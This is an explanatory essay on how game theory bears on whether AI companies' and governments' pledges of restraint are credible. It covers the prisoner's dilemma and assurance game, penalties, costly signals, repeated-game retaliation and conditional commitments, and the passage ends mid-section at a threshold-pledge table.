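# Unconditional and Reciprocal Commitments in AI Governance, and What Makes Them Credible

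## What unconditional and reciprocal commitments are

A commitment in AI governance is a promise by a company or a government about how it will develop, release or use artificial intelligence. Most are promises to show restraint by holding a model back, slowing its development, or adding safeguards that take time and money. Some are unconditional and apply whatever other developers do, while others are reciprocal and apply only if other developers show the same restraint.

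These promises address a choice facing frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general models. Suppose one of them concludes that its next model needs six more months of safety work. If it waits and its rivals do not, it may lose customers, staff and investors, and the public will be exposed to the rivals' models anyway. If it goes ahead, it releases a model it considers unready. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought no company could responsibly keep up maximum speed for much longer. He thought none had sufficiently solved monitoring or alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. Governments face a similar choice. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same week that the United States could not pause because China would not.

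An unconditional commitment is a promise to do or not do something regardless of what others do. It is also unilateral if only one party makes it. A reciprocal commitment binds only if, or only while, named others do the same. For example, a company that unconditionally promises to wait six months before releasing a model will wait even if every rival releases one in the meantime. If the promise is reciprocal, the company may go ahead once any of the rivals it named stops waiting. Either kind of promise is credible when others have good reason to expect that its maker will keep it even when doing so puts its maker at a disadvantage.

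### If-then commitments

Many AI companies' promises depend instead on what the company's own model can do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea in 2023, described these promises as "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or further development until they are.

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger, or tripwire, is a model's ability to coach a malicious person with no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 percent. A company may offer such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract this advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely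 to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Because tests can miss abilities, these restrictions can begin a little early, when results suggest that the tripwire is near.

Karnofsky saw this as a possible compromise. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon would get safeguards soon, while people who doubt such capabilities will ever arrive would agree to little more than a testing programme.

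A single safety policy can contain all three kinds of promise:

- Unconditional: "We will have outside experts test every new model before we release it."
- Reciprocal: "We will hold back our next model for as long as our two largest competitors hold back theirs."
- If-then: "If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, we will not release it until our safeguards reliably block that help."

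Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines plans that the company expects to achieve "regardless of what any other company does", capability thresholds, and an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

The if-then form does not settle what a company must do if its model crosses the tripwire while a rival carries on regardless. Readers have interpreted this differently. One commenter in a LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought it would be strange to read Karnofsky's wording as a promise to delay only if others delay. But Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could contain an "escape clause", which would free a company from its commitment when a rival outside the rules came close to building more capable models. An escape clause is one form of rival clause, a passage in a safety policy that changes the company's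 duties according to what competitors do. Without a rival clause, an if-then commitment is unconditional once the model crosses the tripwire, but an escape clause makes it partly reciprocal.

### Two games

Whether restraint makes sense for a company depends partly on what its rivals do and on how much it gains or loses in each case. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has two simple models of this situation. In both, companies A and B each choose whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Payoffs include everything the company cares about, from profit to the risk of catastrophe.

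Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the research organisation RAND in 1950, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon recount in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Applied to AI companies, it looks like this:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

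If B restrains itself, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraint. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. A does better by racing in both cases, so it does not need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, when both could have gotten 3 by restraining themselves.

The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, trust dilemma or coordination game, changes two of the payoffs. Each side now gets 5 if both show restraint, but only 3 if it races while its rival holds back, perhaps because the risk of disaster from racing outweighs the benefit of a lead.

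| Assurance game | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best choice now depends on what B does. Neither company gains by changing course alone in two cases: when both hold back and when both race. Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium. Both companies prefer mutual restraint, but a company that expects its rival to race will race too.

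How confident must A be? Let p be the probability that B restrains itself. On average, restraint pays A

5p + 0(1 − p) = 5p,

and racing pays

3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p.

If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, restraint yields 5p and racing yields 1 + 2p, so restraint is at least as good as racing when p ≥ 1/3. If A thinks B has an even chance of holding back, restraint yields 2.5 and racing 2. If A puts the chance at one in five, restraint yields 1 and racing 1.4. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, restraint yields 3p and racing 1 + 4p, so racing is better whatever the value of p.

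The one-third threshold depends on these payoffs. In any assurance game, the threshold is the loss from holding back alone (here 1 − 0 = 1) divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from matching a rival's restraint (here 5 − 3 = 2). The more a company would lose by holding back alone, the more confident it must be that its rival will hold back too.

### Which game AI development resembles

The two games differ in what a company or country would do if it knew that its rival was holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma it would race for the win, and in the assurance game it would hold back too. Public debate often overlooks this difference. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies called for an international means of slowing development, and Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, described the companies' position as a classic prisoner's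 dilemma because any company that slows alone risks defeat. That risk is present in both games, since holding back alone yields 0 in both tables. Bessent's remark about China also fits both games.

People disagree about the answer largely because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is and how much the winner gains. Abraham and colleagues built a model in which both games appear. Two countries pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, and each chooses a baseline or an accelerated path. The first to arrive gets a payoff F and the other a smaller payoff S. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c for the added danger. Let x be the chance that a country on the baseline path still arrives first against an accelerating rival. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

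(0.5 − x)(F − S) > c,

and an assurance game when c is the larger.

Suppose, for illustration, that F is 10, S is 2 and x is one quarter. Two countries on the baseline path can each expect 6. A country that accelerates alone can expect 8 minus the loss from the danger. If that loss is 1, the country can expect 7 from accelerating and is tempted to do it. If the loss is 3, it can expect only 5 and does better to match its rival's restraint.

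*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, examines how likely disaster must be for the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to become an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained. A side that wins with a system it can control gains W. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability q, both sides suffer a loss D. Mutual restraint has a payoff of 0, while racing against a restrained rival has a payoff of (1 − q)W − qD. Racing is therefore worse than mutual restraint once q exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50 percent if losing control is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both publicly put the probability of disaster at 10 percent or higher. One reader objected that the leaders who decide may value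 winning far more than this assumes, since superintelligence might greatly extend their own lives.

The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. In Ash's view, a country cannot risk holding back because it would have no way to retaliate if it discovered its rival's superintelligence already running. The formula W/(W + D) does not include the harm from such a defeat because it compares racing with restraint for a side whose rival is holding back, and that side cannot be beaten either way. A side that holds back while its rival races can be beaten, so the harm from defeat affects how confident it must be in its rival's restraint before holding back is the better choice. Suppose W = 1, D = 9 and q = 20 percent. If the harm from losing the race is 1, a side does better to hold back once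 it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do so. If the harm is 5, that threshold rises to 71 percent. A government that greatly fears defeat may therefore race even in an assurance game.

People who agree that superintelligence would be decisive still draw opposite conclusions about racing to build it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that states that understood the stakes would see that falling even months behind could be permanent. He also argued that any arms control would be unstable because racing ahead would be too easy. Katzke and Futerman start from the same premise in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), but argue that if superintelligence could overpower a nuclear-armed state, a race to build it would invite preemptive attack, and losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. Rational states would therefore prefer mutual restraint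 and would race only if they expected others to. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

The two sides need not be playing the same game. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled a leading state and a lagging one, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys of experts. Depending on the payoffs, both states race, both pause without needing any assurance, or both face an assurance game. In another case, the leader prefers to pause, while the laggard prefers to race because it sees a small chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues stress that governments act on the danger they perceive. Perceiving the danger may not be enough to make them pause, however. *Superintelligence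 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that adjust their speed of development over time and can pace it, meaning slow down to let safety work catch up. In the main comparison, only racing is stable when risk is low, only pacing is stable when risk is high, and either can be stable in between. The companies care about a disaster only because it would end their own profits. If they also weighed the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

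These papers all assume the payoffs or draw them from expert opinion. None observed what a company or government does when it knows its rivals are holding back, so the models cannot establish which game describes the real situation. The difference matters because it changes how B responds to a promise from A. If A promises restraint unconditionally and B fully believes it, B chooses the action with the higher payoff, which is racing in the prisoner's dilemma (5 rather than 3) and holding back in the assurance game. A reciprocal promise changes B's choice in the prisoner's dilemma to one between mutual restraint, with a payoff of 3, and mutual racing, with a payoff of 1. But B can accept that promise only if something stops A from racing to get the 5 once B has held back.

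### Belief, keeping and effect

Three questions about a promise are easy to confuse: whether others believe it, whether its maker keeps it, and whether it changes what others do. A company may keep a promise that its rivals never believed, and lose time without gaining anything. In another case, rivals may believe the promise and use the delay to overtake the company. A company may also break a promise after competitors have copied it, while those competitors still follow the rules they adopted.

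Revising a policy can make one company's commitments more reliable and still lower the standard across the industry. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI assessed Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. GovAI preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments that the company would not follow in practice, but it also worried that other companies would treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

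What counts as keeping a promise also varies. Outsiders can check an unconditional promise to wait by knowing only whether the company waited, but for a reciprocal promise they must also know what the named rivals did. Companies can hide their progress, and Fudenberg and Koh found that a longer delay before rivals see it makes pacing harder to sustain. If a rival races first, a company can race too without breaking its reciprocal promise, so such a promise can be kept without producing any restraint. An if-then commitment depends on a judgement about whether the company's own model has a particular capability. The company usually makes that judgement itself, and Karnofsky conceded that it will probably never be possible to rule out the capability completely.

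## Game theory of unconditional pledges

A company that makes an unconditional pledge gives up an option, which can leave it better off. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so simply refusing to pay more won't convince him. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he would rather walk away. A seller who knows about the bet does best to accept $16,000.

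The bet works only if the seller can see it and the buyer cannot cancel it. Even then, Schelling noted, the seller might find the third party and pay them a modest sum to release the buyer.

Just as a buyer might give up an option in the hope of a lower price, an AI company that pledges not to race gives one up in the hope that its rival will hold back too. The rival's choice depends on whether it believes the pledge and on what it would gain by racing while the company holds back.

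### Why others discount a promise

Suppose company A promises in January to hold back a model in June. To judge the promise, company B asks what A will want to do when June comes. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does, so B expects A to race and ignores the promise, even if A is sincere in January. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because in June A will not want to carry out the plan it wanted others to believe in January.

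Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but once free he would have no reason to keep quiet. Both would gain from a binding promise, but neither can find a way to make one. Companies can bind themselves more easily because others can sue them. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts.

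### When talk is enough

Some promises are credible without anything to back them. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) examines messages that have no direct effect on the sender's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be verified. In one example, a job applicant would find a job beyond her ability stressful and one beneath it boring. She has no reason to lie about her ability, so an employer can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays more, the employer learns nothing from what she says.

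Farrell and Rabin proposed two tests for a statement about what the speaker plans to do. The statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if only a speaker who planned to carry it out would want the listener to believe it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A's pledge to hold back is neither self-committing nor self-signaling. A would still want to race if B believed the pledge, and A wants B to believe it even when it is false. In the assurance game, the pledge is self-committing because, if B holds back, A gets 5 by holding back too and only 3 by racing. It is still not self-signaling, because A wants B to believe the pledge even if A plans to race. Racing gives A 3 if B holds back but only 1 if B also races.

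The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded from this second failure that talk achieves nothing in such games. Farrell and Rabin found his argument strong but suspected that talk would help a good deal. The payoffs partly support their view. If A expects B to believe what it says, A does better by telling the truth and holding back. A therefore has a reason to deceive B only if A already intends to race because it fears that B will. This makes talk least useful between companies that already distrust each other.

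A company might also say that it has assurance-game payoffs because it considers racing more dangerous than losing. But a company with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would want its rivals to believe this about it too, so they cannot tell from the claim alone which kind of company is making it.

### What a penalty changes

Suppose A will pay a penalty k if it breaks its pledge. The penalty might be a fine, a forfeited bond or the loss of customers. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's payoffs become:

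| A's payoff | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its pledge | 3 | 0 |
| A breaks its pledge | 5 − k | 1 − k |

If B holds back, A does at least as well by keeping its pledge as by breaking it when 3 ≥ 5 − k, so the penalty k must be at least 2. If B races, the condition is 0 ≥ 1 − k, so a penalty of 1 is enough. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, the penalty must be at least 1 + p. An unconditional pledge has to hold whatever B does, so it needs a penalty of at least 2.

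Now suppose the penalty is 3 and B is certain that A will hold back. B still does better by racing, which leaves A with 0. A would have gotten 1 if it had made no pledge and both had raced. The pledge is fully credible, but it makes A worse off without restraining B. The public may still be safer with one company racing instead of two, but A's payoff already includes whatever weight A gives to public safety.

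In the assurance game, A prefers to hold back if B does, even without a penalty. If B races, A gets 0 by keeping its pledge and 1 − k by breaking it, where k is the penalty, so a penalty of 1 is enough to make the pledge hold in both cases. B can work this out, so it holds back too. Both companies get 5, and A never incurs the penalty.

The pledge can work even if B has doubts, because B only needs to think there is at least a one-in-three chance that A will hold back. A smaller penalty can also be enough if A has some confidence in B. If A thinks there is a one-in-five chance that B will hold back, racing is worth 0.4 more to A than restraint, so a penalty of 0.4 cancels that advantage.

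A may not know B's payoffs. Let r be the probability that B has assurance-game payoffs, and suppose that both companies would race if A made no pledge. If A also has assurance-game payoffs, a fully credible pledge gives it 5 with probability r and 0 otherwise. The pledge is worth making when 5r is at least 1, A's payoff when both race, so r must be at least 20 percent. This threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to lose. If holding back alone were worth −5 to A instead of 0, r would have to be at least 60 percent.

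### Paying in advance or on breach

Penalties are one of two ways to make a promise costly. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes sinking costs from tying hands. A leader sinks costs by spending something now that he cannot recover whatever happens later, as when he mobilises troops. A leader ties his hands by creating audience costs, which means that the public at home will punish him if he does not follow through. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

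In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon introduced audience costs with a model of a crisis in which the penalty for backing down grows the longer a public confrontation lasts. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, which led Fearon to suggest that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

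An AI company, A, could sink costs by deleting a half-trained model, or tie its hands by announcing a pause to its staff and customers so plainly that everyone would notice a breach. The two acts work differently. A sunk cost is lost whether or not A keeps its promise, so it does not change what A will want to do later. In the prisoner's dilemma, if A spends 2 in advance and B holds back, A gets 1 by restraint and 3 by racing, so it still races. Spending in advance can only reveal what A already prefers. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, points out that researchers often confused commitment with signalling until Fearon separated them.

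For a signal to reveal A's preferences, its cost must lie between two amounts:

insincere party's gain from being believed < cost of the signal < sincere party's gain from being believed.

A signal meets what game theorists call the separating condition when only a sincere company finds it worth sending. Here a sincere company has assurance-game payoffs, and an insincere company has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Suppose that company B has assurance-game payoffs and will hold back only if it believes company A. A sincere A gets 5 if B believes it and 1 if B does not, so it gains 4 from being believed. An insincere A also gains 4, because it gets 5 by racing while B holds back and 1 otherwise. A separating signal would have to cost less than the sincere company's gain and more than the insincere company's. Both gains are 4, so with these payoffs A cannot prove its sincerity by spending money.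 If racing alone were worth only 4 to an insincere A, its gain would be 3, and a signal costing 3.5 would separate the two types.

A signal can also separate sincere companies from insincere ones if the insincere ones lose more by sending it. Brandon Yoder explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) that a dishonest sender must lose something by sending a credible signal, but an honest one need not. A company that lets inspectors monitor its computing centres might lose little if it plans to hold back, and a great deal if it plans to race in secret.

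A penalty for breach has the same advantage, since a company that keeps its promise never incurs it. If the penalty is above 2, even an insincere A does better by keeping its pledge, so B no longer needs to know whether A is sincere.

Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds two intermediate forms. The first is "reducible costs", which the sender pays in advance but can recover by keeping its word. For example, a refundable deposit of 2 gives A the same incentive as a penalty of 2, and nobody has to collect the money after a breach. The second is "installment costs", which fall due over time, such as the cost of maintaining a military base abroad. These can raise the original problem again if the sender can stop paying.

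Many real acts both sink costs and tie hands. Mobilising troops, for example, costs money and makes victory more likely if war comes. Branislav Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) puts both effects into one model and finds that bluffing is possible. Fearon's result that leaders never bluff therefore depends on treating the two effects separately.

### Whether audiences punish a broken promise

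Audience costs exist only if the audience cares about the breach. Snyder and Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), looked for them in international crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders preferred to keep their options open and made vague threats they could later reinterpret. A leader who wanted to back down could say that the opponent's action was not the kind he had warned against, or that a token response had fulfilled the threat. The public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched the leader's words. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

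Marc Trachtenberg similarly argued in 2012 that democratic leaders avoid statements that would bind them, and that their opponents pay little attention when they do make them. Slantchev replied in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (2012) that these claims are hard to reconcile. Leaders would have no reason to avoid clear commitments if they could break them without consequence, and if clear commitments do bind leaders, it is unclear why opponents would ignore them. He also cited a case from Trachtenberg's own evidence, the Moroccan crisis of 1911, in which the German government stirred up nationalist feeling and then suffered heavy political damage for a retreat the public saw as humiliating.

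Slantchev's reply shows that audience costs can be real even when they are rarely visible, because leaders who fear them will avoid incurring them, but it does not show that they are large or reliable. Slantchev conceded that theorists have struggled to explain why an audience would punish a leader for backing down.

That debate is about threats, and promises of restraint probably have weaker support. Yoder argues that a hawkish public is unlikely to punish a leader for withdrawing a concession to a rival, and survey experiments suggest the same. A leader could commit himself to restraint by publicly embracing pacifism, but this would also restrain him toward hostile third parties. An unconditional pledge by an AI company has the same drawback, because it restrains the company toward every rival, including those that have promised nothing.

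Yoder also notes that a rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do once it is strong. By the same reasoning, a company's restraint while it is behind is poor evidence of how it would behave in the lead.

Whether anyone punishes an AI company for abandoning a pledge of restraint depends on the audience. Employees or customers who wanted the restraint may do so, but investors who expect to profit from a faster release have little reason to.

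### Unknown payoffs and rewritten promises

These calculations take the payoffs as given, but no outsider can observe them directly. A penalty of 2 is enough when racing alone pays 5 and mutual restraint pays 3. If racing alone paid 50, the penalty would have to be 47. A company that expected to win control of a decisive technology might not be deterred by any fine, especially if it doubted that anyone could collect the fine afterwards.

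A company may also be able to rewrite its promise before breaking it. Suppose a breach would reduce A's payoff by 3, but amending the pledge first would reduce it by only 0.5, through bad publicity. Against a restrained rival in the prisoner's dilemma, A can amend the pledge, race and get 4.5, which is more than the 3 it would get from restraint. The effective penalty is therefore the smaller of the two. AI companies usually write their own safety policies and can revise them, as Anthropic did in 2026.

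Schelling warned that any loophole the other side can see weakens a commitment from the start. He advised people making threats to leave little room for judgement and to tie their commitments to visible acts. An AI company that promises to delay a model "if the risks are unacceptable" still decides which risks are acceptable. A promise not to release any new model before 1 January is easier to check, though the date may have little to do with the danger. But even a precise promise needs a penalty controlled by someone other than its maker. Schelling thought that who can commit, and how, was mainly an "empirical and institutional" question.

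## Game theory of reciprocal pledges

If company B believes that company A will match whatever B does, and A can respond at once, B's choice in the prisoner's dilemma is between a payoff of 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing, so B does better to hold back. If B races anyway, A gets 1 by matching, instead of the 0 it would get under an unconditional pledge.

B has little reason to doubt that A will retaliate, since A prefers racing if B races. But unless breaking the pledge would lower A's payoff by at least 2, B may doubt that A will forgo the 5 it could get by racing while B waits. Even where nobody can impose such a penalty, the two companies may deter each other from racing if they expect to face the same choice many times.

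### How quickly a rival must notice

Suppose A and B choose again in every period. Each holds back until it finds the other racing, then races forever. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value a company places today on a payoff of 1 in the next period, so a company with δ = 0.9 values that payoff at 0.9 now. Let L be the detection lag, counted here as the number of periods a company can race before its rival responds.

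If both companies hold back for ever, each gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If A starts racing, it gets 5 in each of the L periods before B responds and 1 in every period after that, which is worth

(5 − 4δ^L)/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^L, or

δ^L ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

For a reciprocal pledge to hold, a payoff that arrives when the retaliation starts must be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today. With a lag of one period, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough. With a lag of four periods it must be about 0.84, and with twelve about 0.94. A greater temptation to race also raises the required discount factor. If racing alone yielded 50 instead of 5, it would have to be about 0.96 even with a lag of one period.

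Cooperation is possible even when players learn of each other's moves late. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) and *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) both extend the folk theorem to games with such lags. Under this theorem, sufficiently patient players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. Mutual restraint and endless racing are both such outcomes, so the theorem does not predict which one companies will reach.

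Permanent retaliation is an extreme threat. Once both companies are racing, both would gain from a new truce, and a company that expects one has less to fear from breaching the pledge. If retaliation lasts only two periods, the discount factor needed to deter a breach with a lag of one period rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. Retaliation for a single period is never enough, because the company that breaches gains 2 now and loses only a discounted 2 later.

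B may also have to infer a breach from patchy evidence. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who keep testing whether the others' behaviour fits an agreement and who punish permanently once the evidence against someone is strong enough. The paper compares this to financial auditing and to anti-doping programmes that track athletes' biological measurements over time. One test keeps the chance of ever punishing an innocent party below a chosen limit, but it deters only cheating that follows a constant pattern. Another, which tests separate batches of evidence, deters any pattern of cheating but does not guarantee that limit. A company that waits for stronger evidence before retaliating also gives a cheating rival more time.

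### A race that can end

Ordinary impatience is probably a small problem for this kind of deterrence. A company that values next year's payoffs at 90 percent of this year's could tolerate a detection lag of more than six years. But the race may end, and retaliation is worthless after that. If the race has a chance h of ending after each period, δ(1 − h) replaces δ in the condition. When h is 10 percent per month, the same company could tolerate a lag of only about six months.

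Reciprocal pledges are even harder to sustain when both companies know which round will be the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both companies race in it. Since they will do so regardless of what happened earlier, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Friedman and Oprea's *A Continuous Dilemma* traces this argument to private correspondence by the mathematician John Nash, which Merrill Flood quoted in 1952.

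AI companies do not know which round will be the last, but they may expect the race to end with a prize so large that the winner need not fear retaliation. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a lag of one period, holding back forever is worth 30, while an ordinary breach is worth 14 (5 now plus later payoffs worth 9 today). If a breach also has a probability w of winning control of the technology, and control is worth 100 in total, counted from the next period, the breach is worth 14 + 81w. This exceeds 30 once w is above about 20 percent. If control were worth 1,000, a chance of about 2 percent would be enough. Two companies might therefore match each other's restraint for years until one of them came close to the decisive step. A rival that foresaw this would have a reason to race earlier.

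### Tit-for-tat and mistakes

A company can also match its rival one round at a time by following a rule called tit-for-tat, which means holding back in the first round and then copying the rival's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered this rule in two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit-for-tat beat 13 other entries in the first tournament and won again in the second, which had 63 entries. Axelrod thought it succeeded partly because it is nice (it never races first), provocable (it retaliates at once) and forgiving (it returns to restraint when its rival does).

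Tit-for-tat's success depended on its opponents. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the runs. But the programs were unusually cooperative, choosing restraint 75 percent of the time, partly because entrants knew the result of the first tournament and wrote their programs to suit it. When Knight and colleagues added more than 200 later strategies, programs trained by machine learning took most of the top places, and tit-for-tat did not make the top 16.

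Mistakes cause more trouble. Suppose A and B both use tit-for-tat and A wrongly believes that B has raced. A races in the next round, B copies A in the round after, and they keep taking turns racing, averaging 2.5 each instead of 3. Another mistake can leave them both racing. If mistakes keep happening at random, however rarely, all four combinations of moves become equally common in the long run and the average falls to 2.25. Grim (1996) points out in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* that two companies would get the same average by tossing coins. Tit-for-tat also lost its lead in the tournament when Knight and colleagues reversed 1 percent of moves at random.

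Molander (1985) found in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage without inviting exploitation. Generous tit-for-tat always answers restraint with restraint, but forgives a breach with probability q. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015) give Molander's limit on q in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, which is 1/3 for these payoffs.

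Both numbers come from asking when a rival could profit from being forgiven. A rival that races once and then returns to restraint gains 2, then loses 3 in the next round if the other side retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − q. Racing once brings no net gain if 3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so q can be at most one third. A rival that always races gets 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4q. This is no better than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint as long as q is at most one half.

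Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached the same figure by simulation in 1992. They let 100 strategies compete in a population where the more successful ones spread and every strategy made occasional mistakes. The first strategies to spread were those that nearly always raced. Once these had eliminated the strategies that were easy to exploit, a near-copy of tit-for-tat overtook them, and a strategy that forgave about a third of breaches then replaced it. Nowak and Sigmund called tit-for-tat "the pivot, rather than the aim" of this process. Grim reproduced their result, but found that a forgiveness rate of two thirds did best when strategies competed only with their neighbours on a grid.

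*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that generosity does well against players who have not adapted to mistakes, but that contrite tit-for-tat restores cooperation faster against players who have. A contrite player accepts retaliation for its own mistakes without hitting back.

These results are a weak guide to how forgiving an AI company should be. Axelrod's games lasted 151 moves on average, and no single breach could decide them. The one-third limit also assumes that companies value later rounds as much as the current one. With a discount factor of 0.8, the limit falls to one sixth. Below two thirds, a company would gain from a single breach even if retaliation in the next round were certain.

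### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Companies that face a choice only once cannot rely on later retaliation. Two companies could each promise in advance to do what the other does, but they would keep those promises whether both held back or both raced. Conditional promises can also contradict each other. In an example from *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010), two shops each advertise that they will charge $50 less than the other, and no pair of prices makes both advertisements true.

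One solution is to make each side's commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of its action. For example, suppose a divorcing couple face the prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and are aggressive otherwise. If one spouse has hired a flexible lawyer, the other gets a payoff of 3 by doing the same and 1 by hiring a tough one. A flexible lawyer is never the worse choice, so both spouses can hire one and cooperate without repeating the game.

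A spouse who cooperates without a lawyer gets 0 against a flexible lawyer, because the lawyer has no commitment to respond to. Likewise, an AI company that held back without joining its rivals' agreement could end up waiting alone.

Kalai and colleagues proved that, in a two-player game, suitable conditional commitments can support every outcome that the folk theorem allows for repeated games. They also explain how to extend the result to more players. The proof shows what such commitments could achieve if they existed, but not who would create and enforce them. The most familiar example is a legal contract, in which each signature counts only if the other party signs too. The parties must still settle on the same contract, which Kalai and colleagues think is fairly likely if the parties can talk first.

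Computer programs can make this kind of commitment exact. In the program equilibrium that Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. Mutual cooperation is stable if both players submit the same program and it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, because it races against any other program. But two programs written with the same intentions would race against each other if their code differed slightly. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) removed this weakness with programs that use mathematical logic to reason about each other's code and can cooperate without being identical.

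A program could also simulate its opponent and copy its choice, but two such programs would simulate each other endlessly without ever choosing. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε and copying its opponent the rest of the time. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright, and the others copy it. A program that always races would average 1 + 4ε against this program, so racing does no better than cooperating unless ε is above one half.

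Companies cannot inspect one another's intentions the way programs can inspect one another's code. They can read published policies, but a company can amend its policy after its rivals have relied on it. They also have private information that affects what they would agree to. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to players who disclose such information only if others commit to doing the same, and finds that efficient outcomes remain possible.

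### Threshold pledges and mutual waiting

A threshold pledge takes effect only once a stated number of parties have made it. Suppose five companies have the following payoffs:

| Number holding back | Payoff to each company that holds back | Payoff to each company that races |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | – |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 1 |

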